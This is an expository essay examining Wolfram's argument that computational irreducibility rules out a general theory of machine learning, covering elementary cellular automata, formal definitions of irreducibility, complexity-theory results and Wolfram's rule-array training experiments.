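# Computational irreducibility and the possibility of a general theory of machine learning and the brain

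## The claim and the background it needs

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running it step by step. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software maker who coined the term, holds that such processes are common and occur even in very simple programs. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), Wolfram applied the idea to machine learning, the practice of making a program by adjusting it until it fits a set of examples. He concluded that people should not expect a general theory of the usual kind for the resulting systems.

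Wolfram claims that there can be no "general narrative explanation" of what a machine learning system does. A narrative explanation is an account a person can follow of how a system achieves what it does, like the one an engineer could give of a clock. From this he infers that there will be no traditional "general science" of machine learning, such as a mathematical science. He extends the claim to the brain more tentatively, adding "probably also neuroscience" in parentheses. He compares a trained system to a wall that somebody built from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is which stones were available.

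Wolfram allows a loophole. He holds that every irreducible process contains pockets of reducibility, which are features that a person can predict by a shortcut, with substantially less work than simulating every step. He compares this to a gas, whose molecules move in hopelessly complicated ways but which behaves simply in bulk. He expects something similar in large machine learning systems, and points to the smooth curves that appear when engineers plot a system's error over the course of training. But he questions whether such regularities reveal anything about the information processing inside. They may instead resemble an EEG, which picks up the collective activity of a brain without showing what the brain is working out. He also thinks general statements are possible about how easily training can find a system that works. For the rest he looks to ruliology, his name for the study of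 what simple rules do when someone runs them. In *What Is Ruliology?* (2026), he remarks that the field still produces surprises after forty years.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a mathematical theory of how neural networks train is already emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. They want it to predict coarse statistics of the training process, the finished network and its performance, and they say they do not aim to describe everything.

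### Cellular automata

Wolfram's intuitions about machine learning come from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each of which changes at every step according to a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the elementary kind, by the definition in MathWorld's *Elementary Cellular Automaton*, the cells form a single row, each cell holds 0 or 1 (white or black in pictures), and its next value depends on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold 2³ = 8 combinations of values. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and the eight outcomes, read as a binary number, give each rule its name. For rule 30, SciPython's *Rule 30* gives the outcomes 00011110, which is 30 in binary:

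| Left, own and right value | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone can run this rule with a pencil, starting from a row of zeros with a single 1 at position 0. That cell and its neighbours read 010, so it stays 1. The combination is 001 for the cell to its left and 100 for the cell to its right, so both become 1. Everywhere else the combination is 000, which gives 0, so the row is now 111. For the second step, the combinations for the five cells that matter are, from left to right, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 11001. For the third step, they are 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, which give 1101111.

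| Step | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These rows match those in MathWorld's *Rule 30*. After a few hundred steps, the pattern looks largely random, even though the eight-entry table alone generates it. On Wolfram Science, the website for his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram treats this kind of result as the fundamental observation of his whole programme: a simple rule and a simple starting row can produce highly complex behaviour.

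Even here a pocket of reducibility is easy to find. The cell just beyond the left end of the pattern is always updated from 001, and the cell just beyond the right end from 100. Both combinations give 1, so the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step. After n steps it is exactly 2n + 1 cells wide, with a 1 at each end. We can therefore calculate that it is 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps without running it that far, which would take about a trillion cell updates. The same argument doesn't predict the middle cell, which goes 1, 1, 0, 1 in the rows above.

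### Neural networks and training

A neural network is also a large number of simple operations in sequence, with ordinary numbers in place of black and white cells. Its units, called neurons, stand in layers, and numbers flow from one layer to the next. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function φ:

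output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b)

A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1. For the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and the output is 1. For the inputs 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and the output is 0. Without the activation function, every layer would be a linear map (apart from the constant biases). A stack of linear maps is equivalent to a single one, so extra layers would add nothing to what the network can compute.

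The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and they fix which function it computes. Wolfram's introductory example has about 100 of them. Large modern systems, as Simon and colleagues note, have hundreds of billions. Nobody chooses such numbers by hand. Training starts from random values and changes them little by little so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, for instance the average squared difference over all the examples. The basic method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L of the loss shows, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little, and each training step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

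θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters after t steps, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the move. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and output wx, and its only training example is x = 2 with the right answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2(wx − 6)x = −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. One more step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps move the weight towards 3, where the loss is zero. In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes the gradient for all the parameters together by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards and reusing the intermediate results.

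Training usually involves some randomness, at least in the starting weights. Wolfram trains his small network several times on the same function and gets different weights and a different loss curve each time.

Both camps say that none of this machinery is hidden. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can write down the exact equations of the learning process and record every weight at every moment; they see complexity as the obstacle. Wolfram agrees that anyone can trace all the computational steps of a trained network, but he denies that the trace is an explanation. In his own experiments, he replaces the neural network with a rule array, a grid that can use a different cellular automaton rule at each position and step. The choice of rules corresponds to the network's weights, and he trains the array by changing one rule at a time.

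### What a theory could be about

"A theory of machine learning" can mean at least three things, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. One kind of theory would explain why a particular network gives a particular output, such as why Wolfram's small network returns a value near 1 for the input −1.1. A second would explain the course of a training run, such as why the loss stayed flat for a long stretch and then dropped suddenly, as it does at several points in Wolfram's plots. A third would describe regularities that many trained systems share. Wolfram's runs end with different weights but compute nearly the same function, and a theorist might want to know what such networks have in common and how that changes with their size or their data.

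Wolfram is firmest about how a trained system works in detail, the question closest to that of a single output. Simon and colleagues focus mostly on training runs and the regularities that systems share. They liken their own subject to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to find the features and algorithms inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. A general theory here means a compact set of principles that predicts or explains important properties across many trained systems, but need not account for every detail of any one of them.

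Prediction and explanation can each occur without the other. Within a family of networks, the loss on fresh examples falls along a simple curve as engineers increase the computation, the data and the size of the network, so they can forecast how well a larger network will do. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows why the curve has that shape or what determines its steepness. In Rule 30, by contrast, the eight-entry table is the complete mechanism, and a child can understand how the row above determines any cell's colour. This understanding does not by itself provide a way to find the millionth row without computing the rows before it. Computational irreducibility, as defined at the opening, limits prediction. Wolfram's conclusion is largely about explanation, so his argument needs a step linking the two.

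### The argument in four premises

Wolfram does not set his case out in numbered steps. The following is a reconstruction, which keeps apart some claims that run together in his prose:

1. Some processes have no shortcut.
2. Training selects such processes.
3. A general theory would need shortcuts through them.
4. The remaining pockets of reducibility do not add up to a general science.

The claim that some processes have no shortcut is about computation in general, and its truth does not depend on neural networks. Wolfram bases it on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that even programs with a very simple structure can carry out computations as sophisticated as any. He therefore expects irreducibility in essentially every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple.

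Whether training selects irreducible processes is an empirical question. Wolfram grants that the answer was not obvious in advance, since there might have been reducible ways to solve the problems people give to machine learning. His evidence is his small models, in which training settled on complicated behaviour that happened to do the job. He also argues that irreducibility helps training succeed, because it supplies enough variety and effective randomness for a simple search to reach a solution without getting stuck. He therefore sees a trade-off between power and intelligibility, in which forcing a system to be understandable would cut it off from most of what makes machine learning succeed. In July 2026 he still held that training selects irreducible processes, writing in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* that what training builds is, with overwhelming probability, not an "understandable mechanism".

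The third premise links prediction to explanation. Wolfram supports it with a view of what science is. He writes in the same essay that scientific laws are narratives that human minds can grasp, and that such narratives rely "almost by definition" on pockets of reducibility. If so, a process with no shortcut has no scientific law, and we can only run it and watch.

Wolfram is least definite about the last premise. In 2024 he left open whether the pockets in machine learning would correspond to things that people can measure and care about, and said that anyone seeking a science of the subject would have to hope so. By November 2025, in *What's Special about Life?*, he was more hopeful about the related case of living systems. He evolved cellular automata towards simple goals, such as producing three equal blocks of colour after 50 steps. The successful rules tended to show patches of visible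 mechanism, for which one can give at least a local narrative description, with irreducible behaviour contained between them. He hopes this will lead to a "bulk" theory of living systems, roughly like the gas laws, and to a framework that would cover other systems with the same kind of organisation if adaptive evolution produced them. His 2024 essay describes machine learning as a version of adaptive evolution.

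The argument needs each of its four premises for a different reason. If training favours processes with shortcuts, irreducibility in other kinds of computation is irrelevant. If a theory doesn't need shortcuts through the underlying process, there could be a general theory of trained networks even if they were irreducible in every detail. And if enough pockets of reducibility fit together, the exception Wolfram himself allows would be large enough to overturn his conclusion.

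No engineer trained the brain, so for the second premise to apply to it, evolution and learning within a lifetime would have to do the selecting. Wolfram offers no separate argument about brains in the 2024 essay, and his "probably" seems to rest on the similarity he sees between machine learning and biological evolution.

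## What computational irreducibility means and where it has been shown

Whether some processes have no shortcut depends on what counts as a shortcut. Wolfram proposed the idea of irreducibility in the 1980s and made it a main theme of *A New Kind of Science*, but he has kept the definition informal. His *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* requires only that no method "significantly" reduce the work.

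The word "significantly" excludes two kinds of speedup. A faster computer doesn't count as a shortcut, since it does the same work in less time. Nor does a saving by a constant factor, because a standard theorem shows that almost any program can be sped up that much. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, add that a single finished result can never be irreducible, because the fastest program for it just prints the answer. Irreducibility therefore applies to a process that has a state for every number of steps n, and it depends on how fast the work grows with n.

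### Rule 90 and rule 30

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If black counts as 1 and white as 0, this means a cell turns black when the sum of its neighbours is odd. Each entry in Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it. So if rule 90 starts from one black cell, its nth row is the nth row of Pascal's triangle, with odd numbers coloured black, even numbers coloured white, and an extra white cell between neighbouring entries.

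Entry k of row n in Pascal's triangle is the binomial coefficient C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k things out of n. By an old theorem of number theory, C(n,k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. For entry 2 of row 10, the binary numbers are 0010 and 1010. The only 1 in 0010 is in the twos place, where 1010 also has a 1, so C(10,2) = 45 is odd and the cell is black. Entry 3 is 0011, which has a 1 in the ones place, where 1010 has a 0, so C(10,3) = 120 is even and the cell is white. For a cell in row one million, this method compares 20 binary digits, while running the rule takes about a trillion cell updates.

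Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated when written as arithmetic. The new value is left + own + right + own × right, again keeping only whether the total is odd. Without the product, this would be rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory and shortcuts like those of rule 90. With the product, nobody has found a comparable method. A rule with a product can still have a shortcut, though. Rule 22 also has a product term but treats left and right alike, and *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (April 2026) gives a way to count the black cells in its mth row in about log m steps.

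Zwirn and Delahaye sort the elementary rules by comparing the time it takes to list all the rows up to n with the time it takes to compute row n directly, always starting from one black cell:

| Examples | Work to list n rows | Work to compute row n directly |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 4, 12, 36 | grows like n | constant |
| Rules 2, 6, 16 | grows like n | grows like n |
| Rules 90, 158 | grows like n² | grows like n |
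| Rules 30, 110 | grows like n² | unknown |

Only the rules in the last line could be irreducible in an interesting sense.

### A formal definition

Wolfram's notion mixes two intuitions. The first is that nobody can get the nth state of a process faster than by running it, and the second is that nobody can get that state without going through the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition that captures the second intuition and implies the first.

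Requiring a program to go through exactly the same states would be too strict. A program could compute every row of rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never produce the true intermediate rows, but it wouldn't be a shortcut. The definition therefore allows for nearby paths, in three steps. All the programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape.

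1. An enumerating machine for a process is one that, given n, writes out all the states from the first to the nth in order. It is efficient if no other enumerating machine is faster by more than a constant factor.
2. A machine approximates an enumerating machine if it writes out, in order, a series of intermediate results from which a fixed second machine can quickly recover the true states.
3. A process is irreducible if every machine that computes it works by way of such an approximation.

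From this they prove that no machine can compute the nth state of an irreducible process faster than an efficient enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any program that computes the nth state produces traces of all n states as it runs. Running the second machine on each trace as it appears, and recording the state it recovers, turns the program into an enumerating machine. Each recovery is quick, so all n together add little to the running time. The modified program can't be much faster than the best enumerating machine, so the original can't be either.

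In 2011, Zwirn and Delahaye defined "quickly" to mean that each recovery takes only a vanishing fraction of the average time per step. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, relaxed this to a time of the same order as the average step. For a rule like rule 30, running n steps takes on the order of n² operations, so an average step takes about n. If the time allowed were of smaller order, the second machine couldn't write out the nth row, which has 2n + 1 cells.

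Zwirn also distinguished strongly irreducible functions, for which every n requires the long path, from irreducible ones, for which infinitely many n do. The weaker notion includes, for example, a function whose odd-numbered values are the values of a strongly irreducible function and whose even-numbered values are all 1. Half of its values are trivial, but the function as a whole still seems irreducible. Zwirn's theorems don't cover functions that have no fastest program. Such functions exist, but they seem to occur only when mathematicians construct them on purpose.

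Nobody has yet proved that any particular function is computationally irreducible. The 2011 paper lists some candidates: 2ⁿ written in decimal, n!, the nth prime number, a version of the logistic map (a simple formula that produces chaos), and rules 30 and 110. At least one of them, 2ⁿ, fails by the paper's own theorem. To list all the powers of 2 up to 2ⁿ, a machine has to write on the order of n² digits. But it can compute 2ⁿ alone by repeated squaring (2¹⁰⁰⁰ is the square of 2⁵⁰⁰, which is the square of 2²⁵⁰), which takes about log n multiplications. With fast multiplication, the total work is only a little more than n steps. A similar trick works for n!, and number theorists can find the nth prime without listing all the primes before it. By 2013 Zwirn was using 3ⁿ as an example of a function whose computation can skip many of the earlier values. He also offered new candidates, including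 the number of the first n starting patterns in Conway's Game of Life that are still alive after n steps. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still describes the existence of irreducible functions as an open mathematical problem.

Jonathan Gorard's *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) defines irreducibility differently. Under this definition, a process is irreducible if going from A to C always takes as much computation as going from A to B plus going from B to C. The less computation a direct route takes compared with this sum, the more reducible the process is. Gorard holds that any Turing-complete computation, meaning one that can carry out whatever a computer can, must then be irreducible. This doesn't contradict Zwirn, who wants a proof for a specific function of n, such as the rows of rule 110 from a given start, because a system can be Turing-complete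 and still behave trivially from many of its starting states.

### The open questions about rule 30

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the middle column of the pattern that rule 30 produces from a single black cell. Does the column ever become periodic? Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the column's nth cell take at least on the order of n steps? Running the rule takes about n² cell updates, so even if the answer to the third question is yes, there could still be a much faster method that doesn't carry out every update.

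The experimental evidence all suggests that the column is random. It doesn't become periodic in the first billion steps, which contain 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. Wolfram's statistical tests found no significant departure from randomness, and he failed to train a neural network to predict the cells. But a billion steps don't prove anything about the long run. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose middle column looks random for 251 steps and then seems to stay one colour forever.

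Mathematicians have made the most progress on periodicity. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both become periodic. The proof is short for neighbouring columns. Under rule 30, a cell, its right-hand neighbour and the cell's next value together determine its left-hand neighbour, so two neighbouring columns determine the whole pattern to their left. If both repeated from some step onwards, all the columns to their left would repeat from that step too, with the same period. A column far enough to the left stays white for more than a full period after that step, so it would have to stay white forever, but it turns black when the pattern reaches it.

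Nobody has found a way to make this argument work for one column. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves a special case, that the middle column never becomes constant, whatever finite set of black cells the rule starts from. The same isn't true of Rule 90. If it starts with two black cells, one on each side of the centre, the centre stays white forever by symmetry.

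On the question about work, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (September 2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts. Each is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n one by one, from last to first, and then outputs the colour of the nth cell. This takes only about log n steps. A handful of states is enough for some regular sequences, but the middle column of rule 30 would need at least 8,191. A larger machine, or one of another kind, remains possible. The paper leaves all three of Wolfram's questions open.

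Other parts of the pattern are predictable. The cells a fixed distance m in from the right-hand edge, one in each row, form a diagonal line. The edge cells are always black, and the line next to them alternates between white and black. Each further line is a kind of running total of the two lines to its right. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Nersissian, 2026) describes this structure as successive discrete integration. A running total that records only odd or even has either the same period as its input or twice that period, so line m repeats after at most 2ᵐ steps. For small m this is a pocket of reducibility, because we can find a cell in row one trillion by dividing a trillion by the period and using the remainder. But the middle cell of row n is n places in from the edge, where the period may be as long as 2ⁿ.

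Even the whole of rule 30 has a proved shortcut, though a very small one. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) describes a method that works for every one-dimensional cellular automaton. It first makes a table that gives a cell's colour k steps later from the 2k + 1 cells that can affect it. For k = 3, the table covers 7 cells and has 2⁷ = 128 entries, and it lets the computer jump three rows at a time. Each extra step makes the table four times as large, so k can't usefully grow faster than about log n, where n is the number of steps simulated, and the total work falls from n² to n²/log n. For rule 30, Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a table for 27 steps would fill 4.5 petabytes, and that the program would have to run for about 60 years before it overtook well-written ordinary code. The n²/log n figure assumes that a computer can look up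 any memory address in one step. A Turing machine can't do this, so the result doesn't settle whether rule 30 is irreducible in Zwirn's sense. It does show that "no shortcut" is false in the strictest sense and has to mean "no substantial shortcut".

### Undecidability, chaos and randomness

Several better-known ideas look like irreducibility, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

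A question is undecidable if no program answers every instance of it correctly. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop. Irreducibility is about how long an answer takes to compute. The colour of a cell in rule 30 after n steps is always decidable, because running the rule for n steps gives the answer. A shortcut through the steps of a process also does not settle how the process ends. In October 2026 a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), described a system based on Google's Gemini model that had found rules for 11 small Turing machines and proved them by computer. Each rule covers many steps at once, but nobody knows whether any of the 11 machines will ever stop.

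Chaos is sensitivity to the starting point. A weather forecast fails after some days because small measurement errors grow, even if the model is perfect. Rule 30 starts from an exactly known row, so it has no such errors. A chaotic process can also have a formula that skips the intermediate steps. The logistic map, a textbook case of chaos, repeatedly replaces x by 4x(1 − x). From x = 0.1 it goes to 0.36 and then 0.9216. The nth value is sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ is the angle for which sin²θ = 0.1. Because the map is chaotic, using this formula requires knowing θ very accurately.

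Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The millionth row of rule 30 has about two million cells, but its complexity is tiny because "run rule 30 for a million steps from one black cell" describes it completely. A random string has the highest possible complexity, yet a program that contains it can print it at once. A related measure, Charles Bennett's logical depth, is the time the shortest program takes to produce the string, which seems closer to irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye considered a definition based on each measure and rejected both. One problem is that the answer to a yes-or-no question is always a single 0 or 1, which is neither complex nor deep, but finding the right answer for every n might still take a long computation. Depth also allows a different shortest program for every string, while irreducibility is about one program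 that works for all n.

### What rule 110 proves

Rule 110 is the best understood of the complicated elementary rules. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Its patterns contain small structures that move and collide, and Cook built the parts of a computer from them. Rule 30 has no such structures, and nobody has proved it universal, though Wolfram expects that it is.

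Computer scientists can prove that universal computation has no general shortcut, using an argument that goes back to Turing. A program D takes the text of another program as its input, runs that program on its own text for a certain number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. If a much faster program F gave the same answers as D, it would finish within the allotted steps when D ran it on its own text. D would then output the opposite of F's answer, which is a contradiction, so F can't exist. A refined version, the time hierarchy theorem, shows that a computer can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps but not in n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye use it to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine on all inputs by more than a factor of about log² n.

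In this sense the first premise of Wolfram's argument is true and needs no conjecture. But the proof covers all inputs taken together and uses a problem constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't give a way to tell which ordinary processes lack a shortcut. Wolfram makes the same point about universality, which guarantees that some starting row reproduces a given computation but doesn't show what any particular row will do or how long the computation will take. For example, if rule 110 starts from an all-white row, all later rows are also white, so predicting them takes no work.

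In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, so it is among the problems in the class P that are least likely to become dramatically faster with many processors. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. Some of these problems do become dramatically faster with many processors. If anybody could solve a single P-complete problem in a time that grows like a power of log n, using a reasonable number of processors, the same would be possible for every problem in P.

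This result does not prove irreducibility. Most experts believe that P-complete problems cannot be sped up greatly by parallel computing, but nobody has proved it. The result also concerns the hardest starting rows, and rule 110 may well be easier to predict from a single black cell. Finally, it concerns only very large speed-ups. If someone found a way to predict rule 110 in n^1.5 steps instead of n², the problem would still be P-complete.

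### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram argues for irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated. Predicting a system requires another system, such as a brain or a computer. Wolfram reasons that if the predictor is no more sophisticated than the system, it can't in general compute the outcome faster than the system produces it.

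As evidence, Wolfram points to a prize he offered in 2007 for determining whether a particular, extremely small Turing machine is universal. A proof that it is universal came within months. This supports the principle, but it is only one case. The principle also makes a prediction about rule 30, a much better-known system, that no one has yet been able to check.

A more basic weakness is that the principle uses "sophistication" to mean what a system can compute, while irreducibility is about how fast the result can be computed. Two universal systems can compute the same things at very different speeds. The time hierarchy theorem shows that universal computation as a whole is irreducible, but it does not show this for a particular system running from a particular start, which is usually what people want to predict.

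Computational power also comes in more than two grades. In the 1950s, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some undecidable problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. A system with such intermediate power would be neither simple nor universal. A defender of the principle can reply that these examples are elaborate constructions and that no one has found an intermediate case by searching through simple rules. That reply is fair insofar as the principle is a generalisation about what typically happens, but then the principle can't guarantee anything about a single system. In a 2002 review of *A New Kind of Science*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took up some of the book's questions about complexity using the standard techniques of theoretical computer science, which had been studying the limits of computation for decades.

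In January 2026 Wolfram applied his own method to that field's central question, P versus NP, which is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He enumerated small programs and observed how their running times grow, rather than looking for a proof. This approach can produce exact but limited results. Running every Turing machine of a certain size shows which of them is fastest on the inputs tried, but a slightly larger machine might be faster still, and a different machine might be fastest on longer inputs.

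### Why a missing shortcut is weak evidence

The case that rule 30 is irreducible rests on forty years of failed searches for a shortcut. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains why it is so hard to prove that something has no shortcut in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. To prove that P and NP differ, someone would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of. He believes they do differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

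Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how far a long search can mislead. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods exist, but according to the hypothesis the work must always grow like 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. Most experts believed the hypothesis, and they derived the hardness of many other problems from it.

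In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that month that the new exponent is a multiple of n log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic published its own refutation, and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs. Also in October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote up algorithms, found by an Anthropic model, that refute two more hypotheses. The first was that no algorithm can solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, in substantially fewer than n² steps. The second was that no algorithm can solve all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network, in substantially fewer than n³ steps.

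The evidence for these hypotheses was of the same kind as the evidence about rule 30, but better in one respect. Fortnow's co-blogger William Gasarch explains that 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so a fast algorithm for any of them would have meant a fast algorithm for all. People who worked on the other problems were therefore, in effect, also testing the hypothesis. Nobody has linked the middle column of rule 30 to a family of problems like this, and far fewer people have worked on it.

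Still, the new shortcuts are of little practical use. The exponent for 3SUM fell from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this cuts the work by less than 2 per cent, even ignoring the overhead of the more complicated algorithm. Halving the work would take a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ entries, a number with 377 digits. For shortest paths, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995, which saves even less. The saving for 3-SAT is much larger in theory, but it too grows very slowly. With a million variables, log log n/√(log n) is still close to 1 (taking logarithms to base 2), and Fortnow predicts that the method will never beat the solvers that engineers already use. A shortcut of this size for rule 30 would formally refute Wolfram's claim that it is irreducible, but it would not help scientists predict anything in practice.

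Some famous conjectures about hardness did hold up. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions, which matches the growth rate of the best algorithm, found only weeks earlier. The same month, Anthropic proved that computing a quantity called the permanent of an n × n matrix takes more arithmetic operations than any fixed power of n. For these two natural problems, mathematicians now have the kind of proof Wolfram lacks for rule 30, one that sets a minimum amount of work for every method that does arithmetic on the matrix entries. There is no comparable proof for either problem when programs can manipulate individual bits, as a program for predicting rule 30 could.

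## Wolfram's small models of machine learning

Because nobody can follow the workings of a network with a hundred billion weights, Wolfram removed features from neural networks one at a time, checking after each step that the system could still learn, until it was small enough to draw in full. He bases his claim that training selects irreducible processes on what he saw in those drawings.

### From a neural network to a cellular automaton

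Wolfram began with an ordinary network of about 100 parameters, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Its task was to reproduce a step-like function of one number x, and it was close to the smallest network that could do so. Rounding the weights to a limited set of values did little harm, which suggested that learning doesn't depend on precise real numbers.

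Next he removed most of the connections. In his mesh network each neuron receives input from at most two others, so the network fits on a grid, like a cellular automaton. It had about as many weights as before and learned the same function by the usual method, although he had to replace the ReLU with a smoother activation function. He could now display every intermediate value for every input, but he could see only that something happened near the function's jumps, not how the network arrived at its answer.

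Finally he gave up real numbers and calculus. He took a cellular automaton with three colours, whose rule has 27 outcomes, one for each combination of three neighbouring cells. Starting from a rule that turns everything white, he changed one outcome at a time at random, looking for a rule whose pattern grows from a single cell and dies out after exactly 40 steps. Different random sequences of changes led to different rules that did this, and he could not find in any of them the kind of procedure an engineer would build.

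The method came from Wolfram's (2024) model of biological evolution in *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, which treats the rule as a genome, the pattern it grows as the organism, and the pattern's lifetime as the organism's fitness. The model resembles natural history in several ways. Fitness stays level for long periods and then jumps, as some palaeontologists think it does in the fossil record. A lineage that has started on one way of living longer often can't switch to another, much as branches of the tree of life stay apart. Many genomes also produce the same organism. In one example, the growing pattern used only 18 of the 26 outcomes that were free to vary. Each of the other eight could take any of three values, so 3⁸ = 6,561 rules would grow the same pattern.

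### Rule arrays

Rule arrays restore the freedom of an ordinary network, where each connection has its own weight. Each position at each step uses one of two rules, and training decides which:

1. Pick one element of the array at random and switch it to the other rule.
2. Run the array and measure the loss, such as the distance between the pattern's lifetime and the target, or the total error over all the training examples.
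3. If the loss has risen, undo the switch. Otherwise keep it. Then start again with another element.

The method also keeps mutations that make no difference, and it depends on them because they accumulate until one more change improves the result. When Wolfram accepted only single mutations that improved the result, two-colour automata never got away from the all-white rule, and three-colour automata improved once and then stopped.

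In the first rule arrays, each element used either rule 4 or rule 146, and the target was a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps. Random mutation reached it easily, usually with a tangled pattern. We can work out a very simple solution from the rule numbers. Under rule 4, a black cell between two white ones stays black and its neighbours stay white, so a single black cell draws a straight line down the page. Under rule 146, a black cell between two white ones turns white. It is therefore enough to fill the array with rule 4 and place one element of rule 146 on the line where the pattern should end. Wolfram points out this solution himself and says that random mutation normally misses it.

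He then built arrays from two even simpler elements, each of which takes two cells. The function And gives 1 if both cells are 1, and Xor gives 1 if exactly one is. In one run with a target of 30 steps, the search tried 1,705 mutations and discarded 925. The other 780 contributed to the final array.

For the step-like function, Wolfram represented a number by the position of a single black cell, with the input in the top row and the answer in the bottom row. After 50,000 mutations, an array came close to reproducing the function. Other runs produced different arrays, nearly all of them accurate. He also ran the trained array on every possible top row, including rows with many black cells, which don't represent any number. The most common result was an empty row, followed by the rows for 0 and 1, the two values in the function's steps. But a small change to the top row could switch the result,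 and he found no simple description of which changes would do so.

Mutation worked on other designs too. A discrete network whose connections either pass on a bit or flip it, and whose units take a majority vote, learned the same function in 1,000 steps. A miniature transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learned to continue a sine wave but failed on a more complicated curve. An array in which each position keeps the same rule at every step didn't work well. Wolfram had tried that design in 1985, and he now thinks this is why he saw nothing interesting at the time.

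### Engineered and evolved solutions

Functions with three yes-or-no inputs allow a more systematic comparison, because there are only 256 of them, one for each elementary cellular automaton rule. Xor and And both output 0 when their inputs are 0, so an array built from them must also output 0 when all three inputs are 0. Only the 128 functions with even rule numbers meet this condition. Wolfram used a program that solves logic puzzles to find the smallest array for each, and the hardest seem to need 15 elements. Random mutation also appears able to find a working array for each function, though not always the smallest.

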